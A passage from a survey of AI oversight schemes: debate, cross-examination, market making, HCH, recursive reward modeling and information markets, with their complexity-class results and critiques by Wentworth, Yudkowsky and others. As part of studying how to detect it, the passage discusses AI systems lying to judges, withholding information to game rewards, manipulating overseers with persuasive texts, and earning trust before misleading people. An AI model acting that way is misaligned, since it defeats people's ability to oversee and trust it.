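Finding the best move in such a game can be as hard as the original problem, and Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument".

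The only formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a game small enough for the debaters to play almost perfectly. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge.

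When the liar had to name a digit at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four. To count as a win, it had to beat all nine possible wrong digits on the same image, so these figures are fairly comparable with the judge's accuracy on random pixels. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. Making the liar commit to a digit helped for much the same reason as in the addition game, where Alice has to state both subtotals before Bob picks one.

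The experiment is some evidence that honesty has an advantage when both sides play well. But it provides little evidence about human judges or arguments in words, because the debaters could only reveal real pixels and could not describe them falsely.

### Cross-examination and NEXP

In the PSPACE proof, Alice commits herself by writing down the program's memory at the halfway point. She can't do this if the memory is exponentially large. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that ordinary debate therefore can't go beyond PSPACE. A computer can try one line of play at a time, as with the board game earlier, so it needs only about enough memory for one transcript.

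Their report covers research at OpenAI in 2019, where they ran into a similar problem in debates between people. The debaters had to describe complicated ideas in very little space, and a dishonest debater could keep changing what a phrase meant. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the honest debater disputes the second count, the dishonest one can say that "between" includes 5. If the honest debater objects that this counts 5 twice, the dishonest one can say that "between" excludes 5.

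Cross-examination prevents this evasion. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment it wrote the disputed text. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If asked whether "between" includes 5, it has to pick one meaning, and the honest debater then attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

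Barnes and colleagues report that this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, where a yes answer may have an exponentially long certificate. One of the hardest problems in NEXP shows how this is possible. A short program describes an exponentially long list of conditions, each of them about three true-or-false variables, and there are exponentially many variables in all. The question is whether some assignment of values meets every condition. With 2³⁰⁰ variables, nobody could write such an assignment down, but a debate can still go as follows:

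1. Alice claims that a suitable assignment exists.
2. Bob names one condition that he says her assignment breaks. The judge runs the short program to find out which three variables it involves.
3. Bob asks three separate copies of Alice, all made before he named the condition, for the value of one variable each.
4. The judge checks whether the three values meet the condition.

Each copy knows which variable Bob is asking about but not which condition he has challenged. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, the answers they would give commit Alice to a value for every variable, even though nobody has written the full assignment down. If no assignment meets all the conditions, hers breaks at least one, and Bob names it. If a suitable assignment exists, Alice can choose one in advance, and her copies will answer from it whatever Bob asks. In both cases, the judge checks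 only one condition and three values.

Alice might try to avoid losing by having her copies answer at random. Bob can then work out the more likely answer for each variable. These answers also form a complete assignment, so if no assignment works, they break some condition. The rules let him ask a question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever reply he prefers, so he gets the answer he needs for any one variable with probability at least 99.9%. Repeated questions don't hurt an honest Alice, because her copies always agree.

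Barnes and colleagues sketch a similar argument for a program whose memory is too large to describe. Copies of Alice report the values of single bits of the memory at particular points in the run, and Bob uses these answers to find the false half of the run, as in the PSPACE proof.

This requires even more of the debaters than ordinary debate does. Alice must keep an exponentially large object consistent across all her copies, and Bob must be able to predict what those copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because the debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows.

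Barnes and colleagues also worry that the game may be unstable. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must play the same move or lose, but they can't secretly agree on one. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own. If so, optimal play may not exist unless Bob can predict the copies' answers.

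Some later protocols leave out cross-examination. Prover-estimator debate is a newer version of debate designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether it could bring back both counterarguments and cross-examination without losing that advantage.

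## Market making and the comparative power of the ideal procedures

A debate ends when a judge chooses between two answers. Market making ends with a forecast of what the judge would think after hearing every argument. AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models for this, a forecaster and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training goes like this:

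1. The forecaster states the probability that the human H will answer yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes the argument that will change this forecast the most, in either direction.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecasts stop changing.
4. H reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

If pₜ is the forecast in round *t*, the adversary earns |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change it caused. The forecaster pays a penalty for each forecast,

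−p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when pₜ equals p*.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the first forecast is 70%. The adversary points out that the engineers only tested a small model in a wind tunnel, and the forecast falls to 30%. The adversary then adds that measurements on a finished bridge of the same design agreed with the tunnel tests, and the forecast rises to 80%. No further argument changes the forecast, and H also says 80% after reading both arguments. The adversary earns 0.4 for the first argument and 0.5 for the second. The forecaster's penalties for its three forecasts are 0.53, 1.03 and 0.50, so it would have done best to say 80% from the start. With enough training it should learn to do that, and the developer can then discard the adversary and question the forecaster alone.

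The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader with a persuasive argument would buy shares before publishing it. If the price is 50 cents, $100 buys 200 shares, and an argument that raises the probability to 80% makes them worth $160 on average. If the price is stable even though traders could profit this way, presumably nobody has an argument that would move it.

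Both models have to be myopic, meaning each maximizes only the reward for its current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces to collect more rewards. For the same reason, Christiano had rejected an older proposal by Katja Grace that paid a possible liar for changing the buyer's mind. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage over debate, where a model has to plan to the end of the current debate but no further. He expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

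For questions with more than two answers, the forecaster assigns a probability to every text that H might write. The adversary's reward is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the old forecast fits the new one. Hubinger tentatively thought the result would probably be better than a debate's, because it considers every position that might convince H instead of only two. He had not tested the scheme. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later adapted it to language models that trade on a shared probability.

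### What a settled forecast establishes

If both models are optimal and the forecast has settled, the forecast matches what H says after reading the arguments so far. No single further argument would change it much, because the adversary would already have used that argument. Two further arguments that only work together might still change it if they don't fit into one message.

Hubinger also wants the forecast to be the view H would reach after hearing everything relevant, and he wants that view to be correct. He was unsure it would be correct even if training works perfectly, since some false arguments might convince H more than any true one, whatever counterarguments H hears. A commenter imagined a simpler failure, in which the first message persuades H to give an extreme answer and stop reading. Later messages would then have no effect, so the forecast would be stable.

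Cross-examination might help here too. Hubinger suggests saving a copy of the adversary each time it writes an argument, so that a later version can question the copy and expose a lie. H would then disregard the lie, and the forecast would return to its earlier value, earning the later adversary a large reward. Once the forecaster learns that H always finds out about lies, lies no longer move the forecast, and the adversary has no reason to tell them.

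The forecast might also never settle. Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins show heads. H can look at only ten, one per round, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals a random coin each time, H's estimate goes up or down by half a head, and the forecaster can't know which in advance. The forecast moves by about the same amount, so the adversary earns something in every round. It would earn nothing if the forecaster could predict H's final answer from the start. The adversary therefore does better by staying unpredictable, and H ends up with an estimate between 495 and 505.

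Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he needs, because it accounts for how its own habits affect what the forecaster has learned. A properly myopic adversary would treat the forecaster as fixed and look for the best argument against it. When the commenter asked how to train one, Hubinger suggested some methods but said it was still largely unknown whether they would work.

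Another commenter asked what the forecaster would do with a question that H would need far longer to settle than any in its training, such as asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said he couldn't really answer, because it depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet.

### One addition for the whole list

So far, H has had to reach the answer from the arguments alone, which is a serious limitation. To convince H of the sum of 1,024 numbers, the adversary would need to present about a thousand small steps, whereas a debate needs only eleven. The commenter who described the coins compared this form of market making to NP, since the arguments work like a certificate that H checks in full.

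Hubinger's solution was to let arguments cite the forecaster's own predictions about other questions. Call the forecaster F, like the machine in the definition of HCH. H then listens to only two kinds of argument:

- "The total of position 417 alone is 202, because the number there is 202."
- "The total of positions 1 to 1,024 is 518,294, because F predicts 260,000 for the first half and 258,294 for the second, and these add up to 518,294."

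H can check a look-up or an addition, and can ask F whether it really makes the predictions that the argument cites.

Suppose F is unexploitable, meaning that the adversary can't earn anything by arguing against its predictions. F must then be right about each individual position, because otherwise the adversary would cite the actual number and H would accept it. F must also be right about every pair of neighboring positions that the halving produces. H accepts an argument about a pair only if the adversary cites F's predictions for its two positions, and since those are correct, H would arrive at the correct sum. The same reasoning applies to groups of four, then eight, and after ten doublings to the whole list. If F predicted 518,304 for the total, the adversary could cite F's predictions of 260,000 and 258,294 for the two halves, and H would change its answer to 518,294.

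At the optimum, F gives the correct total at once, and H only has to do one addition to check the argument for it. But H accepts 258,294 for the second half without checking it. If F is still wrong about that half during training and predicts 258,304, the adversary's argument will lead H to say 518,304, and training will reward F for the wrong total. Correct answers have to spread from short lists to long ones, and mistakes can build up along the way, as they do in the tree of copies.

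The proof also requires each argument to cite only questions smaller than the one it answers. Otherwise F could predict that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Both predictions would be wrong but consistent with each other. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circle like this if it is short enough to fit in the transcript. In market making, H has to rule out circles by ignoring arguments that could form them. Hubinger believes H can do this in theory for anything a computer can work out. The commenter answered that people won't manage it in practice, because outside arithmetic it often isn't clear which of two questions is smaller.

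H also has to ignore tempting shortcuts. The adversary might say that it sampled two of 100 numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and therefore estimates the total at 2,500. If it picked two of the largest numbers instead, the true total could be 1,000. Hubinger hopes that a further argument would always lead H to correct a mistake like this.

### What it means to access a complexity class

The induction for the list works for much harder problems, and Hubinger used it to compare market making with the other procedures. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* he generalized the assumptions that Irving and colleagues had made for debate:

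- H can carry out any polynomial-time computation but nothing beyond that.
- The models can be arbitrarily powerful.
- H can consult F during training, and each of F's answers counts as one step of H's work, however long F took to find it.
- Training succeeds completely, so F has the lowest possible loss given H's strategy.

A scheme accesses a complexity class C if, for every problem in C, H has some strategy under which every optimal F answers every instance of the problem correctly. In symbols, let L be the set of inputs for which the correct answer is yes. Then

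∀L ∈ C ∃H ∀F optimal under H ∀x: F(x) = yes if and only if x ∈ L.

H's strategy may depend on the problem, so H can follow one set of rules for adding lists and another for board games. But the strategy has to work for every optimal F. This excludes the infinite tower in which Hugh repeats the machine's answers, because every machine is optimal under that strategy, including one that always answers yes.

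The definition doesn't limit the resources F uses, so F might need exponential time to find its answers. Such a result leaves open what would happen with models that people could actually train.

### The ranking as corrected in July 2020

Hubinger first published a ranking on 16 July 2020, with weak HCH and recursive reward modeling at PSPACE. A commenter sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, and Hubinger published a corrected list on 22 July:

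| Class | Schemes shown to access it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating an unaided human |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making, weak HCH, recursive reward modeling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Strong HCH, market making with pointers |

Both entries for market making assume that arguments can cite F's predictions. The entries for HCH are about amplification, where developers train F to give the answers H gives with F's help. At the optimum, F(q) = h(q, F), which defines HCH.

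In recursive reward modeling, people rate a model's outputs with the help of other models, and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Hubinger showed that this scheme can do everything weak HCH can. The human, H, answers a question q with help from the model, F, then rates F's own answer by how close it is to H's. F gets the best possible rating only if its answer F(q) equals H's assisted answer h(q, F), so the two schemes have the same optimum.

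All the entries are lower bounds, so a scheme might be more powerful than its place in the table suggests. R is provably larger than NEXP, but nobody has proved that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP differ from one another. If they are equal, the three middle rows give the same bound.

### Asking about one cell at one moment

A problem in EXP may need a program that runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps and uses almost as many memory cells. No copy of Hugh could read that memory, but Hugh can still find out the program's output.

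The program can be modeled as a Turing machine. Its memory is a tape, a row of cells with one symbol in each, and a head reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. A typical question in the tree is "What is in cell 12 at time 1,000,000, and if the head is there, what state is the machine in?"

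The head moves by at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells 11, 12 and 13 at time 999,999. Hugh asks three copies of himself about those cells, applies the machine's rule to their replies, and reports the result. For questions about time 0, he looks at the input. If the machine returns to cell 0 when it finishes and stays there, asking Hugh "What is in cell 0 at time 2³⁰⁰?" gives the program's answer.

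The tree is 2³⁰⁰ levels deep, but every message in it is short. A cell number and a time step number each take about 300 binary digits, so a question fits into a few lines. Hugh himself asks three questions and looks up one rule.

Market making reaches EXP in much the same way. In its argument, the adversary cites F's predictions about an earlier time step, and H checks that the answer follows from them under the machine's rule. The induction is over time steps instead of the length of a list.

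Debate can't use this method because its transcript has to stay short. Suppose Alice claims that cell 0 contains a yes at the end. She could state the contents of the three cells one step earlier, and Bob could attack one of them. Each round would take the dispute back only one step, so they would need 2³⁰⁰ rounds. Alice can't use the halving from the PSPACE proof either, because the memory is too large for her to write down. Hubinger tried to extend his induction to debate and found it failed, because debate offers guarantees only for arguments short enough for the human to judge.

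The additional power of weak HCH therefore comes from its depth. If the tree could have only polynomially many levels, it would reach only PSPACE, for the same reason as ordinary debate. Short messages also limit its power. If no question exceeds a fixed polynomial length, there are only exponentially many different questions. If every chain of questions also ends, a computer could answer them all in exponential time, starting with those that need no help, so weak HCH can't go beyond EXP.

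### What pointers assume

Pointers remove this limit on the size of what people can ask about. In Hubinger's proof that strong HCH reaches R, each copy carries out one step of a Turing machine, then passes on the machine's state, the symbol under the head and pointers to the tape on either side. Because the copy handles pointers instead of the tape itself, its work stays small however long the tape becomes.

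For market making, H again accepts two kinds of argument: that the program's next step ends it with a particular answer, or that the next step leads to a new state from which F predicts that answer. F must be right about programs with one step left, then about those with two steps left, and so on.

This requires pointers that nobody can tamper with. In the sorting example, a copy merges two lists by reading only the first number of each. If the model that supplied a list could change it later, or show different numbers to different readers, these checks would be worthless. The list is too long for H to read, so H can't compare all of it with an earlier version.

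Pointers also require the objects they refer to to be stored somewhere. A pointer to a tape needs an actual tape, and a tape with 2³⁰⁰ cells would have more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. R allows tapes far longer than that. Cross-examination and weak HCH, by contrast, can settle questions about an exponentially large object that nobody has written down, because the models only report small parts of it.

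### From forecasts to decisions

Market making rewards arguments that change a forecast, but people also need information for other decisions. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) study the general problem of how to pay for information when the seller knows more than the buyer.

In their example, a buyer states the probability of an event, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. She starts at 10%. A seller knows a striking claim that would raise her estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. After hearing only the claim, she estimates that it improved her expected score by 0.31. After hearing both, she estimates an improvement of 0.04. A seller paid according to these estimates earns more by leaving out the context.

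Their recursive inspection protocol lets other sellers offer the missing context. A buyer posts a decision, sellers offer information at a price, and a language model inspects the offers and chooses which to buy. This choice is also a decision, so the model can post it to the market, where someone who knows the missing context can offer it. That offer may lead to another round, down to a fixed depth. The model then makes its purchases, starting at the deepest level and working back up. It keeps everything it has bought but has to forget any offers it turned down. Game theorists call this a game of imperfect recall.

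The buyer needs to keep the information she buys at every level until she makes her final choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe someone choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. At the first level, sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the second, another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer could use this fact only to decide which first-level facts to buy, she would choose rice. Because she still has it when she chooses her meal, she picks boiled legumes, the best option.

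They prove that the buyer's expected payoff, calculated before any offers arrive, is at least as high under this protocol as under any other rule that doesn't let her use information she hasn't paid for. The proof assumes that the buyer is a perfect Bayesian who maximizes expected utility and that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities. It also takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that sellers would provide better information under this protocol than under another.

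For training AI systems, where producing information takes substantial resources, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different mechanism, which generalizes market making. Copies of one system take turns adding information, and after each contribution H notes which action now looks best. When no copy adds anything more, H uses all the information to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. The copy's reward is that improvement minus a penalty for the resources used to produce the contribution. Unlike Hubinger's adversary, a copy gets no reward for a large change in the wrong direction.

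In the forecasting example, suppose the information is free and one copy supplies only the striking claim. A second copy can earn 0.09 by adding the context, which leaves the first with −0.05, because H now knows that moving to 40% was a mistake. The first copy would have earned 0.04 by supplying both pieces at once. More generally, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and all the others stay silent. Among such contributions, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable to H on its own. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, or they might collude to increase their total reward.

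This equilibrium can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose H prefers option A, although option B is better by 1 unit. One low-cost fact supports B, another low-cost fact seems to refute the first, and a third fact that would answer the refutation costs 100. The first copy won't mention the fact that supports B, because a second copy would refute it and defending it costs far more than it is worth. H therefore chooses A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the correct information, but have not proved it.

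## Arguments over whether the ideal procedures give correct answers

The proofs so far assume that H answers the small questions correctly and that correct small answers combine into a correct large one. Adding a list of numbers meets the second assumption by definition, because the total is the sum of its subtotals. It is much less clear that anyone could assemble a verdict on a new drug or a research plan from answers that take fifteen minutes each.

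### Whether hard problems split into small ones

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail for the same reasons as ordinary ones. He argues that bureaucracies perform badly even though most people in them are decent and try to help. Somebody has to divide up the work, explain each part to the person who will do it, and fit the results together, and few people do this well. Hiring more staff doesn't change that.

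Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. She knows what she wants but not the law, and her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. If the work could be divided cleanly between them, they would write as good a contract as an owner who was also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expects the expert owner to do much better, and points out that people have had centuries, and plenty of financial incentive, to close the gap. A human overseer and an AI system with expert knowledge are in a similar position. Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, proposed testing this by having non-experts work with a model and comparing the results with those of experts who took no part in the training. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody could make this work across different fields without a major conceptual advance.

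A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams explained why splitting a problem among people is hard. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other, until they all understand much of the whole. The best solution to a laser problem may be a different algorithm, which someone asked only about the laser would never suggest. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would get nowhere.

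Cotra, Rohin Shah and Christiano defended the hope that a large tree could bring the same benefits as one person thinking for a very long time. Cotra's example was buying a house. With enough time, she would visit every neighborhood in every city she was open to and compare them on features such as safety and price. Alternatively, many copies of her could each examine one feature of one neighborhood. Other copies would combine these findings into a judgment of each neighborhood, and still others would compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left. For 300 cities with 30 neighborhoods each and 20 features per neighborhood, the work would divide into small tasks: 180,000 inspections, 9,000 overall judgments and 8,999 comparisons.

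Wentworth replied that this simply assumes the problem can be split into parts. Cotra agreed, but said that in a larger oversight scheme the assumption mainly concerns the question of how good an AI system's proposed action is. Shah said the comparison with one person was mostly an aid to intuition, and that safety requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert. Christiano said the comparison would hold if all went well, and that nobody knew whether it would.

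Houses are an easy case, because a copy can judge the parks in one neighborhood without knowing the prices in another. Contracts are harder, since a clause about late deliveries may matter only because the owner's main supplier is unreliable, a fact she doesn't think to mention and the lawyer doesn't think to ask about. Asking the overseers only whether a proposed contract is good doesn't remove the difficulty, because they would still have to notice the missing clause.

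The two sides also disagreed about how much we can learn from real organizations about copies of one person. Wei Dai, who is himself skeptical of HCH, pointed out that the copies share the same values and that their labor is free. He argued that in economists' models, most of the inefficiency in firms and markets comes from people having different interests. Wentworth thought that missing information mattered at least as much. One commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about who could do what. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Dai answered that time-consuming negotiation needn't be a serious problem for a tree with unlimited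 free labor.

Shah added that a developer could work out one elaborate protocol and give it to every copy at once, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if so much depends on it, proposals should make it central and researchers should test it with people. He was less impressed by Shah's point that a hundred rounds of amplification, with two sub-questions per copy, would approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ members. He said that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

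A larger tree also makes the problem of persuasive texts worse. If one copy in a million ignores its question and sends up a persuasive message instead, a tree with 10¹⁰ leaf questions produces 10,000 such messages. The copies further up choose which ones to pass on, so those that reach the top are the most persuasive of the 10,000, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every copy is honest. Wentworth thought that copies of himself would watch for such messages, but he also suspected that most people would wrongly believe this about themselves.

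He accepts that some work can be split. Assembly lines and competitive markets divide it well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a tree has to keep splitting its sub-problems into smaller ones, and a single one that can't be split can spoil every answer above it. Apart from Ought's early experiments, in which people struggled to solve programming puzzles in short shifts, both sides argued mostly from analogy.

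### Knowledge that no copy has

Even a tree that solves hard problems might not deserve trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), to which Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't, so they couldn't order the food they like in Chinese. In the same way, good people in a tree can't direct it if none of them understands what it is doing.

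Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of a person who knows arithmetic, each running for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing all of it down. Yudkowsky didn't think everyday comparisons, such as comparing curvature to acceleration, would let a person without calculus use the method in a design. The copies might succeed by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. But then their good intentions would have no effect on what the program used the method for.

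Christiano replied that he had never claimed good parts make a good whole. He thinks specific kinds of optimization make systems dangerous. He wants to start with weak agents that do none of this optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability but not dangerous optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization together, and that the scheme would achieve nothing if they did. He thought the main disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken down, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

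Yudkowsky also doubted that adding copies would keep improving the answers. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo can keep learning from longer searches because the rules of Go determine who won. He contrasted it with a neural network that finds better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, and then running it for longer, would save time but wouldn't get past the limit, because there is no outside check on which moves are better. HCH also lacks an outside check, since it relies only on Hugh's opinions. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

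Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each person has little time. The proofs neither support nor undermine this expectation, because they assume a human who already follows a suitable strategy.

### Searching through every possible proof

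A tree of copies can make up for a lack of insight by brute force. Copies of Euclid with an hour each would probably not come up with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because in parts of modern mathematics it takes longer than that just to read the definitions. But if someone gave them the rules of formal logic, they could check every text of up to a million characters line by line, and some copy would find a valid proof if one of the texts contained it. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such texts.

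As long as the copies follow the rules and report only whether they found a proof, the tree's answer is reliable because of the rules of logic, not Euclid's judgment. Similarly, in the proofs that weak HCH reaches EXP and strong HCH reaches R, Hugh looks at a few symbols and applies a Turing machine's rule without needing to know what the program is for. These proofs show that a tree can carry out an enormous amount of computation, but they don't resolve Yudkowsky's objection, because he was worried about exactly this situation, in which people run a program they don't understand.

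Brute-force search is also dangerous where no formal rule can check the results. The copies could write out and rate every possible research plan, but people would find some of those texts persuasive enough to give them top ratings even though they weren't good plans, and a search for the highest rating would find them. Yudkowsky expects any optimizer much smarter than the people who approve its work to end up manipulating them. Even the search for proofs is safe only if the copies report only yes or no, because some of the texts they read will be persuasive messages.

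Christiano's plan rules out this kind of search because the search adds capability through dangerous optimization. The tree must therefore find good answers by splitting questions in ways that people understand, so Wentworth's objection applies again.

### Knowing whatever the system knows

People can sometimes check that a system did what they asked, but not that it did nothing else. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also uses the computer's memory chips to send signals to mobile phones. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but nobody knows how to test for everything else it might be doing. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because its work would have only the properties of that person's work. Christiano doesn't think perfect imitation is plausible, and would instead rely partly on an overseer that is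 smarter than the system and can see some of its reasoning.

Such an overseer would have to know everything relevant that the system knows. Christiano (2019) tried to make this precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares an overseer A, such as HCH or a debate, with an arbitrary computation C. To find out what A believes, we ask it. C may not answer questions, so we infer its beliefs by interpreting its behavior in any reasonable way. If C is a chess program, for example, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Different interpretations may give C different beliefs, and A has to do at least as well as C under every interpretation.

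To compare two sets of beliefs, Christiano uses the viewpoint of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for C's. A *epistemically dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

In words, the observer trusts A's estimate of X even after learning what C believes. Say A estimates a 2% chance that a bridge will collapse, and C's internal calculations imply 30%. An observer who knows both numbers should still put the chance at 2%, on the grounds that A has already taken into account whatever led C to its higher estimate.

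No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer A grow with the computation C. A family of overseers is universal if, for every C, the version matched to C dominates it. He hopes A needs only a constant factor *k* more resources than C, so that max-HCH with a budget of *kN* would dominate max-HCH with a budget of *N*. If C designed a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit, an A that dominates C would know about it.

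Some computations look manageable. If C makes predictions by short deductions from axioms, the copies in a tree can follow the deductions and check how well the axioms explain past data. If they explain it well, Bayes' rule makes it likely that the axioms are true, and the copies can then derive everything that C derived. A more alien computation might forecast the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers and reading off one corner. The rest of the table may contain accurate information about the economy, but it is unlabeled, so A would have to search for labels under which the numbers agree with known facts. Christiano hopes that this search isn't much harder than finding C, though he calls the discussion speculative and worries most about opaque computations that "just work".

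Christiano also doubts that HCH or debate would be universal with an unrestricted human, because some inputs would probably make a person behave badly. But restricting what Hugh reads would take away knowledge he can use only when he reads longer texts. From Hugh's point of view, the restricted tree would then know less than he does, so it couldn't be universal. The definition even requires A to know every fact the observer knows, including a random number the observer has just thought of. Christiano considers this dependence on an observer a flaw of this particular definition and hopes a better one will avoid it.

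### The Ramanujan challenge

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) raised a case that is difficult for universality to handle. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many through flashes of insight he couldn't explain and credited to his family goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. Zhu asked whether HCH could know everything an AI theorem-prover with Ramanujan's style of thinking would know.

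A famous story about Ramanujan illustrates the dispute. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to *n*, and the numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. If *n* is between 50 and 500, what are *n* and *x*? The answer is *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, since the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. A tree could find this by trying every length of street, and anyone can check it by addition. Ramanujan instead replied at once with a continued fraction that gave the solutions for streets of every length. The continued fraction for √2 gives these solutions. For example, one of its approximations is 577/408, where 577 = 2 × 288 + 1 and 408 = 2 × 204.

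Zhu accepted that step-by-step verbal reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He thought universality required reproducing those intuitions. One commenter thought that Zhu exaggerated the difference between Ramanujan and other great mathematicians, and that a system that can imitate today's Fields medalists should be able to imitate Ramanujan too.

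Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed, and reason in the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason why it should take little computation. It might require new theory, for example about how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The necessary budget could then grow much faster than Christiano's *kN*. If *N* is a million steps, a budget of 10*N* is ten million steps, while a budget of *N*² is a trillion.

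This matters much more when people have to act on a hunch that has no proof than when they only want to know whether a theorem is true and the system can supply a proof. If 99% of the system's earlier hunches were correct, that is good evidence about the next one. But a system whose strategy was to earn trust and then mislead people on an important occasion would build up the same record. To tell the two kinds of system apart, the overseer would need to know why the system gives the answers it does.

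Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement, under which the overseer would reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. This would be safer, but the overseer would also reject a system like Ramanujan, and lose its valuable abilities, if reverse-engineering it exceeded that budget. Dai also noticed that if the overseer understands everything in the model it is training, then training amounts to programming the model by hand through many small nudges, and ordinary programming might be more efficient.

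### Mistakes in unknown places

People also get small questions wrong, and a majority vote doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a partial remedy in his work for UK AISI. He starts from a plan N that gives the right verdict if H makes no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. He then adds an assumption about the other mistakes:

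G: H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The distribution μ says how likely each question is to come up. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong. In the debate, Bob not only attacks Alice's statement but also chooses a classifier R, which marks some questions as rejected by giving them the value 1. There are two rules:

- **Rewrite:** If a rejected question goes to H, Bob can replace H's answer with anything he likes.
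- **Infrequent:** Bob can reject only a small share of questions, so that Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. To see why this helps, suppose G holds and Alice defends a false statement by relying on H's mistakes. Those mistakes make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, so Bob can replace H's answers to exactly those questions with correct ones. The debate then goes as it would with an H who makes no mistakes, and Alice loses. But Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

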